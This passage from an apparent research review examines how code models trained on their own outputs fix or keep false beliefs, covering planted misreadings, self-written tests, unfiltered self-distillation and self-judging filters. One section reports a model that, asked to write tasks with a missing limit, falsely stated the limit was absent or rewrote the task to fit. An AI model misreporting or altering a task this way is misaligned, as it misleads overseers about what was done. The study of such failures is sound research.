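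In a related comparison, the researchers put the faulty code in the prompt of a new conversation. Adding the task description made no significant difference, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faults at a lower rate than the others but caught more of them. This is probably because a model that has seen the code takes the expected result from it, so its test runs the faulty line and passes despite the wrong output.

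Both percentages are low partly because the researchers selected hard faults. The tests behind the 25% are also only partly independent. Writing them in a new conversation hides the faulty program from the model, but the same model may misread the description again.

Reading the code does have the advantage that a tester can choose inputs to expose a specific bug. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates how far each street lamp must shine to light a whole street, but leaves out the stretch before the first lamp. On a street of length 10 with lamps at 8 and 9, it returns 1 instead of 8. A tester who sees only the task would have to find this input by luck.

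Tang and colleagues therefore trained a model to read the code and write tests that break it, but they rewarded a test only if its expected output matched that of a correct reference program. The model can thus use the code to choose inputs while the outputs are checked against an independent source, which a loop that has only its own model lacks.

### An experiment with known false beliefs

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tracks four errors known in advance to find out which errors a self-training loop can correct. The study used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and called an error a belief if the model's answers repeatedly followed the same wrong rule. Two of the beliefs concerned Python and were already in the model. The researchers planted the other two, both misreadings of task descriptions, by fine-tuning the model on examples that contained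 them.

| False belief | Truth | How often the model's answers followed the belief |
|---|---|---|
| `round()` rounds halves away from zero | It rounds them to the nearest even number | 61% |
| `//` and `%` round the quotient toward zero | They round it down | 41% |
| "The k-th smallest" counts from 0 (planted) | It counts from 1 | 99–100% |
| "At most n" means less than n (planted) | It includes n | 75–92% |

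The last belief is easy to follow on a small example. Take the list `[4, 9, 9, 12]` and the task "count values at most 9". The right answer is 3, because the 4 and both 9s count. A model that reads "at most 9" as "less than 9" counts only the 4 and answers 1. If the same model writes a program for the task, the program contains the misreading too:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, n):
    return sum(x < n for x in xs)    # should be x <= n

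count_at_most([4, 9, 9, 12], 9)      # returns 1
```

Python runs this program correctly, but the result is the wrong answer to the task. Running code shows what the code does, but not whether that matches the description.

One round of the loop had five steps:

1. The model wrote up to 3,000 tasks. Each contained a short program, and tasks about misreadings also contained a one-sentence description of what the program should do.
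2. The researchers computed an answer key for each task. They ran several versions of the experiment, each with a different source for the key.
3. The model tried each task eight times, writing a short rationale and an answer. In tasks about misreadings, it saw only the description and the input.
4. The filter kept the tasks on which between one and seven of the eight answers matched the key, with at most two matching samples per task.
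5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these samples and used it for the next round. Unlike STaR, they continued from the previous round's model.

Chauhan and colleagues had the model predict what a program returns because writing code would not have exposed the false beliefs about Python. A program that calls `round()` gives the same result whatever its author believes about rounding. In a loop like NExT, a rationale with a false statement about `round()` could therefore pass the tests in every iteration.

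### Three conditions for a correction

For the loop to correct a belief directly, at least one task must meet three conditions:

- **The task touches the belief.** The belief and the truth must give different answers. "Count values at most 9" does this for `[4, 9, 9, 12]`, but "count values at most 10" does not, because the answer is 3 under either reading.
- **The key contradicts the belief.** The key for the first task must be 3. If it is 1, training rewards the misreading.
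- **The model sometimes gives the right answer.** At least one of the eight answers must be 3, or the filter discards the task.

The rule keeps only tasks solved one to seven times out of eight because training on a task the model always solves would improve it little, and a task it never solves provides no correct sample to train on. GRPO likewise gets no training signal from a group of answers that all pass or all fail. But the rule also leaves the model's most consistent errors uncorrected, because it drops the tasks where they occur. If a model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including it.

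#### The model's own code as the key

In the first version of the experiment, the answer key came from running the model's own program. Chauhan and colleagues checked the keys of "at most" tasks in three rounds. In all 1,302 tasks, the program had counted only the values below the limit. The experiment required the key to contradict the model's belief, but it never did.

In the second version, the original model, without the planted misreadings, wrote a new program for each description, and the program's output became the answer key. A control group trained only on unrelated topics. The researchers planted the belief both strongly and weakly, and ran each version twice. The table shows how often the model correctly answered new "at most" questions whose list included the limit, before training and after three rounds.

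| | Before | Own code as key | Original model's code as key | Unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly planted, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 2% |
| Strongly planted, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 28% | 2% |
| Weakly planted, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 23% | 4% |
| Weakly planted, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 29% | 4% |

The model never got above 3% with its own code as the answer key, but it reached 23% to 58% with the original model's code. The researchers continued the best of these runs for three more rounds, and it reached 88%.

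The failure of the model's own answer key follows almost directly from the experiment's design, because the examples used to plant the misreading included programs that contained it, and the model learned to write such programs. The experiment shows that a loop can't correct a misreading once it has reached the code, but it doesn't show how often natural misreadings reach the code.

Training the model on its own answer key made it follow the misreading more often in some runs and less often in others. Where the misreading was weakly planted, the share of answers that followed it rose from 75% to 83% and 88%, mainly because the model made fewer other mistakes. Where it was strongly planted, the share fell from about 92% to 81%, but the model gave other wrong answers instead.

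The other key succeeded in a best case, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that the original model did not have the belief. Developers usually don't know their model's errors in advance, so they can't choose a model without those errors to write the key. A model from another company might have the same ones. The researchers cite evidence that different families of language models make correlated errors, and a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found correlated errors in programs that people had written independently. Even the original model sometimes counted from 0, so it wrote wrong keys for 5% to 34% of the tasks about the k-th smallest value.

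#### A belief held on nearly every sample

The belief that "the k-th smallest" counts from 0 barely changed in most runs, although most of the related answer keys were correct. In the first round of one run, the key was correct for 395 of the 428 tasks that the researchers could check. But the model almost never gave the right answer, and the filter let through only one task. After six rounds, 96% of the model's answers still followed the belief.

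The filter accepts more tasks once a belief starts to weaken. In the run that reached 58% on "at most" questions, it accepted 9 tasks in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114. But the early counts did not predict how fast a belief would change, since this run had started with the fewest accepted tasks of the four. In one additional run, the belief about the k-th smallest value started to move when the model had trained on only eight such tasks, two of them with a wrong key, and later fell suddenly to 61%. Chauhan and colleagues do not know why.

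They suggest that more attempts (as in NExT's first round), hints (as in STaR), or examples from another model could get a correction started, but they tested none of these.

#### False beliefs about Python

Running code works much better against false beliefs about the programming language, because the Python interpreter follows the language's actual rules. The table shows how often the model's answers followed each belief after three rounds, with results from the two runs separated by a slash.

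| Answer key | Rounding of halves | `//` and `%` |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61% / 62% | 41% / 42% |
| Output of the executed program | 4% / 4% | 10% / 6% |
| Model's predicted output, kept only if execution agreed | 16% / 19% | 5% / 17% |
| Model's predicted output, unchecked | 67% / 42% | 36% / 23% |
| Output of executed programs on unrelated topics | 37% / 56% | 33% / 39% |

Both beliefs fell sharply when the key came from execution. The last row shows that training on other topics can also weaken a belief, though much less and not reliably. Whether or not the key came from execution, the model became more likely to claim that `int("3.0")` returns a number, when the call actually raises an error. This belief rose from 14% to between 19% and 38%, depending on the version, though none of the training targeted it.

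### New wrong rules

The corrections also came with new errors. The researchers found them by testing the model on neighbouring cases, where the old belief had given the right answer.

| Old belief | A case that corrects it | New rule that fits the case | Where the new rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most 9" means less than 9 | `[4, 9, 9, 12]`, limit 9: 3, not 1 | Count up to the next value in the list | Same list, limit 10: 4 instead of 3 |
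| `%` rounds the quotient toward zero | `-7 % 3` is 2, not −1 | Add the divisor when the signs differ | `-90 % 9`: 9 instead of 0 |
| Halves round away from zero | `round(54.5)` is 54, not 55 | Round halves toward zero | `round(55.5)`: 55 instead of 56 |

The error about limits was the most consistent. When the limit did not appear in the list, the model increasingly counted too many values. In the run with the best correction, the share of such answers rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six. The share reached 18% to 24% in the other three runs, but stayed at or below 7% when the key came from the model's own code. The error never occurred on lists with no values above the limit, so the model had not simply started adding one to its answers.

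A test with only questions that expose the old belief would have shown the model rising to 88% correct, but it would have missed the drop on neighbouring questions from 37 to 23 right answers out of 50.

The evidence for the other two rules is weaker. When the answer keys came from running the code, the model gave the divisor as the answer to 29% to 38% of `%` problems in which the operands had opposite signs and divided exactly, compared with 10% before training. But one control run with no relevant training tasks reached 19%. The rule about halves appeared in only one of two runs.

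One likely cause is that every correction amounted to "count the value equal to the limit as well", which fits both the correct rule and the rule of counting up to the next value. This happened because only four of the 10,924 "at most" tasks that the model wrote in these runs had a limit that was missing from the list. The researchers may have caused this imbalance, since the limit was in the list in all of their planting examples.

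#### Rationales that reached the right answer

The rationales in the training data suggest another cause. Chauhan and colleagues examined 840 rationales from "at most" tasks. In 95 (11%), the model listed a value above the limit and still reached the answer in the key. In 241 (29%), it first stated the false belief, for example that "at most 9" means strictly below 9, then gave an answer that contradicted it. One rationale reads: "the values below 9 are 7, 1, 13, 7, so there are 4".

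For example, given `[4, 9, 9, 12]`, a model might overlook one of the 9s and wrongly include the 12. It then lists 4, 9 and 12, and its count of 3 matches the key. The sample passes, and fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to include values above the limit.

Such rationales were more common at the start. In the first round, 18 of the 69 rationales that the researchers could analyse listed a value above the limit. When a model consistently makes the same mistake, its few right answers often come from a second mistake that cancels the first. In the earlier calculation, b is small at the start, but sound rationales are so rare that unsound ones still make up a large part of what passes.

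This is some of the most direct evidence that an outcome filter can let wrong reasoning into the training data even when the answer key is correct. The new counting error could have come from these rationales, the one-sided tasks or the planting examples, and the experiment can't separate the three causes. The loop was also small, with 76 to 466 training examples per round in this part of the experiment. A larger model trained on more varied tasks might behave differently.

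### When the model changes the question

If one-sided tasks cause the new counting error, adding tasks whose list doesn't contain the limit should reduce it. Chauhan and colleagues tried to add such tasks in two further runs by asking the model to write them, but all 2,061 of the resulting tasks that they could check had the limit in the list.

The model had often put the request into the description instead. In some descriptions, it wrote that the limit does not appear in the list, although it did. In others, it changed the task by adding a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count". With that clause, the correct answer for `[4, 9, 9, 12]` and a limit of 9 really is 1.

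An independent key can't help here because the original model followed the changed description, counted only the values below the limit, and produced the same key as the model with the false belief. The researchers had assumed that two matching keys meant the limit was missing from the list, so in one run they added 51 to 83 of these tasks to the training data in each round. Both runs corrected the misreading more slowly than the earlier strongly planted runs, reaching 14% and 10% after three rounds. Neither run had any tasks of the intended kind, so it is still unknown whether such tasks would prevent the new error.

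The planted examples explain part of this failure. When the original model received the same request, the limit was missing from the list in 27% of its tasks. But it also rewrote descriptions. In 31 of the 124 tasks that still had the limit in the list, it falsely stated that the limit was absent, and in 36 it excluded the limit from the count. It added no such clauses when the request didn't mention a missing limit, so the request's wording probably caused them. The researchers recommend checking the inputs of generated tasks directly, which here would have taken one line of code (`n not in xs`).

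A stricter check on the program would not have caught the changed descriptions. *Propose, Solve, Verify* describes rewards from unit tests as "brittle and prone to error propagation" and replaces them with formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every possible input, so weak tests are no longer a problem. But if the model has written into the specification that the limit itself does not count, a program that returns 1 for `[4, 9, 9, 12]` will still pass verification.

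## Training on outputs that nobody has checked

Tests, answer keys and proofs all miss some errors, but developers usually assume that an imperfect filter is better than none. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (April 2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple reported large gains from fine-tuning code models on the models' own answers to programming problems, without running the programs or checking correctness in any other way.

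### One answer per problem

The whole method, called simple self-distillation, fits in a few lines. The settings shown are the ones for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the model that improved most.

```python
kept = []
for problem in problems:              # about 10,000
    answer = model.sample(problem, temperature=1.6, top_k=20, top_p=0.8)
    if not empty_or_one_line(answer):
        kept.append((problem, answer))
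new_model = finetune(model, kept)
```

The last two sampling settings remove unlikely tokens, which is called truncation. With `top_k=20`, the model can choose only among the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Setting `top_p=0.8` narrows the choice further to the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. The loop runs once, and the only filter drops empty answers and one-line stubs.

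The table shows results on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition problems from early 2025. The last three models reason at length before they answer.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
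| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |

All six models improved, but the ones that reason at length gained only 2.1 to 5.3 points. The smallest gain, by Qwen3-30B-Thinking, amounts to about three problems out of 131. On an older set of 374 problems, that model gained 0.8 points, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5.

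Better sampling settings alone could not produce these results. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

Some of the smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% at writing shell commands. Llama's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number. The scores of the two 30-billion-parameter models changed by less than two points on every other benchmark.

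### How a model learns from its own samples

It is not obvious why this training should change a model at all. If a model trains on samples drawn from exactly its own probabilities, the average update is zero. With p(v) as the probability of token v,

Σᵥ p(v) · ∇ log p(v) = Σᵥ ∇p(v) = ∇1 = 0

Training on a sample makes the model more likely to produce it again. If the samples follow the model's own probabilities, these updates cancel out on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the earlier loops, the updates don't cancel because a filter removes failures. Here they don't cancel because temperature and truncation change the probabilities used for sampling.

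Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this argument by training Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own unfiltered answers to trivia questions. In their standard version, which used truncation and trained on each answer twice, the model's uncertainty about its own text fell by 60%. When they removed the truncation and trained on each answer once, the uncertainty stayed flat, as the equation predicts, though they ran this version only once.

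Zhang and colleagues explain why the change helps with code by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program, forks and locks. At a fork, several tokens could each lead to a working program. The body of `largest`, for example, could begin with `best`, `return` or `if`. At a lock, only one token makes sense, such as `xs` after `for x in`. A high temperature helps at forks because the model tries different approaches, but it lets in wrong tokens at locks, so any single temperature is a compromise.

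They illustrated the effect with a simulation that has 16 possible tokens at each position. One training step with mild truncation changed the probabilities like this:

| | Lock, before | Lock, after | Fork, before | Fork, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token that leads to success | 75.0% | 94.8% | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| Most likely other token | 5.5% | 5.2% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| Tokens still possible | 16 | 2 | 16 | 5 |

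At the lock, the right token gained nearly all the probability that the unlikely tokens lost. Training raised the chance of getting through three locks in a row from 42% to 85%. At the fork, five options remained, so the model could still try several approaches. The best temperature for the simulated model rose from 0.64 to 2.09, because higher temperatures now caused fewer errors at the locks, and its best overall success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%.

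The same trade-off appears in the training loss, which splits into three parts:

loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D + constant

No term in the loss depends on whether a program works. K is the probability the model gives to the tokens that survived truncation, so the first term removes the unlikely tokens. H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the survivors. When the temperature T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so training spreads the probability more evenly. D measures how far the model has moved from the original model's preferences among the survivors, and its term keeps that distance small.

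Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the model gave less probability to unlikely tokens, and raising the temperature spread its choices over more of the likely ones. This also explains why pass@5 often rose more than pass@1.

### Gibberish as training data

If this account is right, the quality of the sampled programs should matter little. Zhang and colleagues tested this, again with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, by raising the temperature to 2.0 and switching off truncation. They trained on all the answers, even though about 62% contained no code that a script could extract. One answer began with 12 lines of sensible Python and then turned into a mixture of words from several languages.

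Pass@1 still rose from 42.4% to 48.1%, and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. These are the best results from 100 combinations of training length and temperature, all scored on the test problems, so they are somewhat too favourable. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, and several with settings close to the best one came within about two points of its score. The gain disappeared when the temperature at test time was too high.

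The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that the model learned from its own good programs. The proposed mechanism doesn't fully explain the result either. According to the theory, a model that perfectly fits untruncated samples behaves just like the original model at a higher temperature, but no temperature the researchers tried raised the original model's score above 43.5%. Real training fits the samples only partly, and something about that imperfect fit seems to help.

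### What happens to a false belief

The errors in the gibberish were mostly random, so the model had no consistent false claim to learn. Because a real misconception recurs across samples, these results do not show that a model can safely learn wrong reasoning.

With the sampling settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the method could reinforce a false claim that a model already makes in most samples. Python rounds 2.5 to 2, the nearest even number. Suppose a model writes "`round(2.5)` returns 3" in 95% of samples at a temperature of 1 and gives the right value in the other 5%. Raising the temperature to 1.6 changes these probabilities to 86% and 14%. The false value alone exceeds the `top_p` threshold of 80%, so truncation removes the right one. Every sample then contains the false claim, and training pushes its probability toward 100%.

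If the probabilities were closer, with 60% for 3 and 40% for 2, both values would remain, and the higher temperature would bring their probabilities slightly closer together. So the method can weaken an uncertain error, but it strengthens a confident one, exactly as it would strengthen the correct token at a lock where that token is already the most likely. In the simulation, the most likely token at the first decision was wrong, and training raised its probability from 32.9% to 40.6%.

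*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that concentrating probability on a model's existing answers cannot, on average, correct the most common answer where it was wrong, or reliably solve problems that the model never solved before. Simple self-distillation also spreads probability at forks, where several continuations are plausible, and this can bring out solutions that the original model rarely tried. The experiment used at most ten samples per problem, which is too few to show whether the trained model solves problems that the original could never solve.

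Zhang and colleagues also did not rate the written reasoning. Their closest measure is CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out the input or output of a short function. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which gained 13 points at writing programs, rose from 90.3% to 91.6% on inputs and fell from 82.9% to 81.1% on outputs. It seems to have become better at writing programs without understanding them better. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained about ten points on both parts.

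Repeating the procedure can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the model became more confident over five rounds, but its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed (57.3% to 56.7%). Accuracy on the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Truncation made this worse with each round. At the start, one token was so likely at 73% of positions that truncation removed every alternative, and after five rounds this happened at 90% of positions. The experiment used a small model and no code, but the same process could entrench a false claim about a programming language.

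Unfiltered training can also lower performance, according to *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026). In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a strict filter allowed gains to continue from one round to the next. The model had to turn a one-paragraph description into a complete video game, and the filter kept only games that the game engine could launch. The resulting model beat one trained on reference examples on all 25 test tasks, although the filter did not check the reasoning behind the games.

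### Keeping the failed attempts

Other evidence against filtering comes from experiments that deliberately kept wrong answers. The largest, in *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), used distillation rather than self-training. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write reasoning and programs for competition problems, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the data.

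| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Only programs that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Only programs that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The unfiltered set is three times as large as each of the other two, which could explain its lead. But those two are the same size, and the model trained on failed programs still beat the other by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench. The two models scored almost the same on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues therefore left wrong programs in their final dataset of 736,712 samples.

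Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar effect for mathematics in *Hint Tuning*. To shorten the reasoning of a small Qwen model, they trained it either on 1,000 of its own reasoning traces or on just the 421 that ended in a right answer. Training on the larger set gave higher scores, with 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 33.3% on the HMMT 2025 competition.

This second result is much weaker than it looks. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and six problems, and the filtered set was less than half as large. The original model scored 73.3% on AIME, so both versions of the training lowered its score there. The scores also vary a lot. When Fan and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem in their main experiment, what appears to be the same model scored 32.7% on HMMT, about the same as the filtered version's 33.3%.

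Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to break up a problem, check intermediate results and correct itself. This is plausible for code too, because a single mistake can make a program fail, and most of the statements that Wang, Huang and colleagues checked in software agents' runs were true. But neither experiment measured whether the trained models also repeated the false steps.

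### The problems that a filter removes

Ahmad and colleagues explain their result differently. The failed programs came from harder problems than the correct ones, so the two training sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness.

A filter causes this difference automatically. If a model succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a problem, the number of samples that pass the filter is proportional to p. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 98.5% of its attempts at easy LiveCodeBench problems, 79.8% at medium ones and 37.4% at hard ones. The table shows how a training set built from equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems would split at those rates.

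| Difficulty | All samples | Correct samples | Wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 46% | 2% |
| Medium | 33% | 37% | 24% |
| Hard | 33% | 17% | 74% |

Filtering halves the share of hard problems, and the wrong samples are mostly from hard problems. Training on the wrong samples therefore exposes a student to far more reasoning about hard problems. The filter in *Hint Tuning* had a similar effect, mainly removing long attempts at hard problems. The lengths of all 1,000 traces had a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens, compared with 8,300 for the correct ones.

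Neither experiment compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so their results can't separate the two effects. They show that losing hard problems can hurt more than removing wrong programs helps, but not that wrong programs are better training material than right ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with self-written tests, accepting programs that had failed some tests doubled the training data but lowered pass@1 on MBPP.

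Developers can also keep a filter and correct the balance between easy and hard problems. They can sample hard problems more often, as Ni and colleagues did, or limit the number of samples per easy problem, as in ReST-EM. Simple self-distillation needs no correction because every problem contributes one answer. That cannot be the main reason it works, though, since training on gibberish also helped most on hard problems.

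### Explaining failures instead of imitating them

A filtered training set leaves out any problem that the model never solves, however often developers sample it. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such failures without training the model to repeat them. A software agent tries to fix a problem in a real project and sees the test results. It then writes a short explanation of an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and what it should have done. The researchers train the model only on the explanation, giving the tokens of the attempt a weight of zero. They include both successes and failures, and they don't filter the explanations for truth.

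On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. Leaving the final verdict and the test results out of the prompt gave the same 49.2%, so the explanations did not depend on the verdict. The agent could still see the output of any tests it had run during the attempt.

The content of the unchecked text seems to matter here. In a separate test with a single update, the researchers gave double weight to the parts of the explanations that described corrections. The model then succeeded in 54.4% of its attempts at 64 training problems, compared with 50.6% when all parts counted equally. In recorded attempts, the training also made 32% of the steps that GPT-6 Astra judged correct more likely, but only 21% of those it judged incorrect. With GRPO, the two shares were nearly equal.

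The evidence that the method can learn from failures alone is weaker. Light and colleagues trained separate models on single tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. The success rates on two of these tasks rose to 1.75% and 3.29%. A model that already succeeds 1.75% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing 64 times in a row, so training may not have improved performance on the first task at all. The success rate rose more clearly, to 12%, on another task, which the original model had solved twice in 64 attempts.

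The model trains on its own explanations of its failures, so a mistaken explanation becomes training data. Suppose that an agent fails to repair `largest` and writes that the loop skips the first element, when it does not. An outcome filter would discard the failed attempt and its reasoning, but this method would train on the false explanation. Light and colleagues warn that self-written explanations can reinforce mistakes, but they did not measure how many of the explanations in their own work were true.

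## When the model judges its own work

Many programming tasks come without tests, and training on unchecked answers doesn't always help. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, such training made a model slightly worse at programming, but the same model improved when it trained only on answers it had approved itself.

This kind of check is a **self-judging filter**, in which the model being trained scores its own samples and the developers keep those with good scores. An **external filter** applies a rule that does not depend on the model, such as requiring that a program compile or pass fixed tests. One advantage of a self-judging filter over tests is that the model could read the two explanations of the bug in `largest` and reject the one that says the loop skips an element. But a model that wrote this claim may also accept it when judging. The explanation and its check then share an error, as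 also happens when the expected answers come from the model's own program.

### How accurate the judge has to be

As with tests, a judge can make many mistakes and still improve the training data, as long as it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 40% of the answers are right. If a lenient judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, 43% of the accepted answers are right. If a stricter judge accepts 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, that figure rises to 67%, although the judge rejects 40% of the right answers.

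Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from filtering the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes the answers and a model g that judges them,

gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers after filtering by g − accuracy of f's answers

In a self-judging filter, f and g are the same model. If fine-tuning copies the accepted answers well, the model's accuracy should rise by about the size of the gap. Accuracy can also rise for unrelated reasons. Two of the models Song and colleagues trained improved by more than the gap because they learned to put their answers in the required format.

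The researchers measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models and having a model judge each answer once. In mathematics, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every kind of check. When the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, the gap as a share of the largest possible gain grew steadily with the computing power used to pretrain the model.

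On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model size, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. A mistake about Python's `round()` may be similar, since the model would check its answer against the same wrong rule. Most models gained nothing from judging their own solutions to small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Of the four Qwen-2 models, only the largest improved, from 9% to 26% accuracy.

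The gap also shrinks when the model trains on the answers it accepted. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when the judge reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, and after one round when the score was the probability that the model gave to the label "Correct". Meanwhile, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model lost some of its rarer right answers. Song and colleagues suggest that it failed to identify those answers as correct and converged on wrong answers for some questions.

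Combining checks helped. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three different checks each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. None of these experiments involved code.

### How a model can learn from its own scores

A model's scores for its own work contain no information that the model didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training with these scores can still help by making existing knowledge easier to use. In this process, which they call sharpening, the model learns to produce directly the answers that it would score highest.

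In the version they analyse mathematically, the score of an answer y to a question x is simply how probable the model finds it:

score(y) = log p(y | x)

Computing this score for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest score can be very hard. Suppose a model is writing the body of `largest`. It has a 60% probability of starting a loop, but that is split among many ways to write the loop, none with a total probability above 10%. It has a 40% probability of writing `return max(xs)` and stopping. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts the loop, even though `return max(xs)` is by far the most probable complete program.

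To find such answers, sharpening has the model write N answers to each question. The developers keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on it. The N needed depends on the average of 1/p(y\* | x), where y\* is the highest-scoring answer to question x. If the model gives that answer a probability of 1%, it takes about a hundred samples to see it once. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method that only draws samples and scores them can avoid needing this many.

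This helps only if the model's most probable answers are also good ones, which the theory assumes. The researchers tested this assumption with seven models on six tasks, taking the most probable of 50 answers to each question. This often beat picking the most likely token at each step. On competition mathematics, one model's correct answers were noticeably more probable than its wrong ones.

The assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong. Sharpening then makes the model more likely to repeat a false claim such as "`round(2.5)` returns 3", as simple self-distillation does.

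### Three checks and unanimous votes

*Self-Verified Distillation*, by Tony Lee and Percy Liang of Stanford University, applies a much more demanding check to code. They started with 9,168 programming questions and used no tests or reference solutions. In their main setting, the procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each question.
2. It reads an answer without the question, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real one. This is meant to catch answers to a different task.
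3. It looks for false statements, calculation errors and faulty logic in the answer.
4. It works out its own solution and accepts the answer only if it judges it complete and at least 95% correct.
5. It repeats each of these three checks five times, and a single "no" rejects the answer. The first accepted answer to each question goes into the training set.

This procedure never runs the code. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved problems from two periods of LiveCodeBench, with one attempt per problem.

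| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| Unfiltered answers | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| One answer per question, three votes per check | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Four answers per question, one vote per check | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| Eight answers per question, five votes per check | 49.0% | 41.9% |

The main setting raised the scores on the two tests by 3.9 and 4.4 points. The abstract adds these gains together to report an 8.3-point improvement in coding. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters gained about two points on each test, and one with 8 billion gained 4.2 and 5.8.

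Lee and Liang conclude that more answers and more votes generally improve the result, but the pattern is less clear in code. One answer per question with three votes did almost as well as the main setting and used a small fraction of the computation, while four answers with one vote left the model worse than when it started. Differences of a few points between settings may be partly due to chance.

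The comparison with unfiltered training is more convincing, because the filtered version scored about six points higher on both tests. The filter may have worked by removing wrong answers, but it also removed every question with no passing answer, so the two training sets contained different questions. The results don't include the share of accepted answers that were correct, which would show directly how well the judge worked.

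The evidence about the judge is better in mathematics. The researchers also used the same checks, without any training, to choose among eight answers to each test problem. This raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.3% to 68.0% on the AIME 2026 competition and from 39.3% to 45.3% on HMMT. Since the model had not changed, the improvement must have come from its ability to recognize good answers.

In mathematics, a training filter that asked the model five times whether the answer was correct raised scores by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. Lee and Liang credit the variety of the checks. But with five votes each, the three checks also produced 15 verdicts instead of five, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of more verdicts.

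### What more votes can't fix

Like extra self-written tests, repeated votes remove only errors that the judge catches some of the time. Suppose 45% of a model's answers are right. Each vote approves a right answer with a probability of 98% and most wrong answers with a probability of 80%. But one wrong answer in ten rests on a false belief that the judge shares, so every vote approves it. If the votes are otherwise independent, the result depends on their number as follows:

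| Unanimous votes required | Right answers accepted | Right share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 58% |
| 15 | 74% | 82% |
| 45 | 40% | 77% |

When an answer must pass every vote, the first additional votes remove most of the ordinary mistakes. Later votes mainly remove right answers, which are occasionally rejected by chance. Answers based on a false belief that the model holds both when writing and when judging always pass, so they make up a growing part of the training set. Different kinds of checks could help, but only if at least one exposes the false belief.

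The checks in *Self-Verified Distillation* cover reasoning as well as code, since the model is prompted to look for faulty logic and judge whether the process is correct. In that respect, the filter is stricter than any test of the program. But the experiments measured only how many problems the trained models solved, so they don't show whether the models' explanations became more accurate. Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

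### Five rounds of decline

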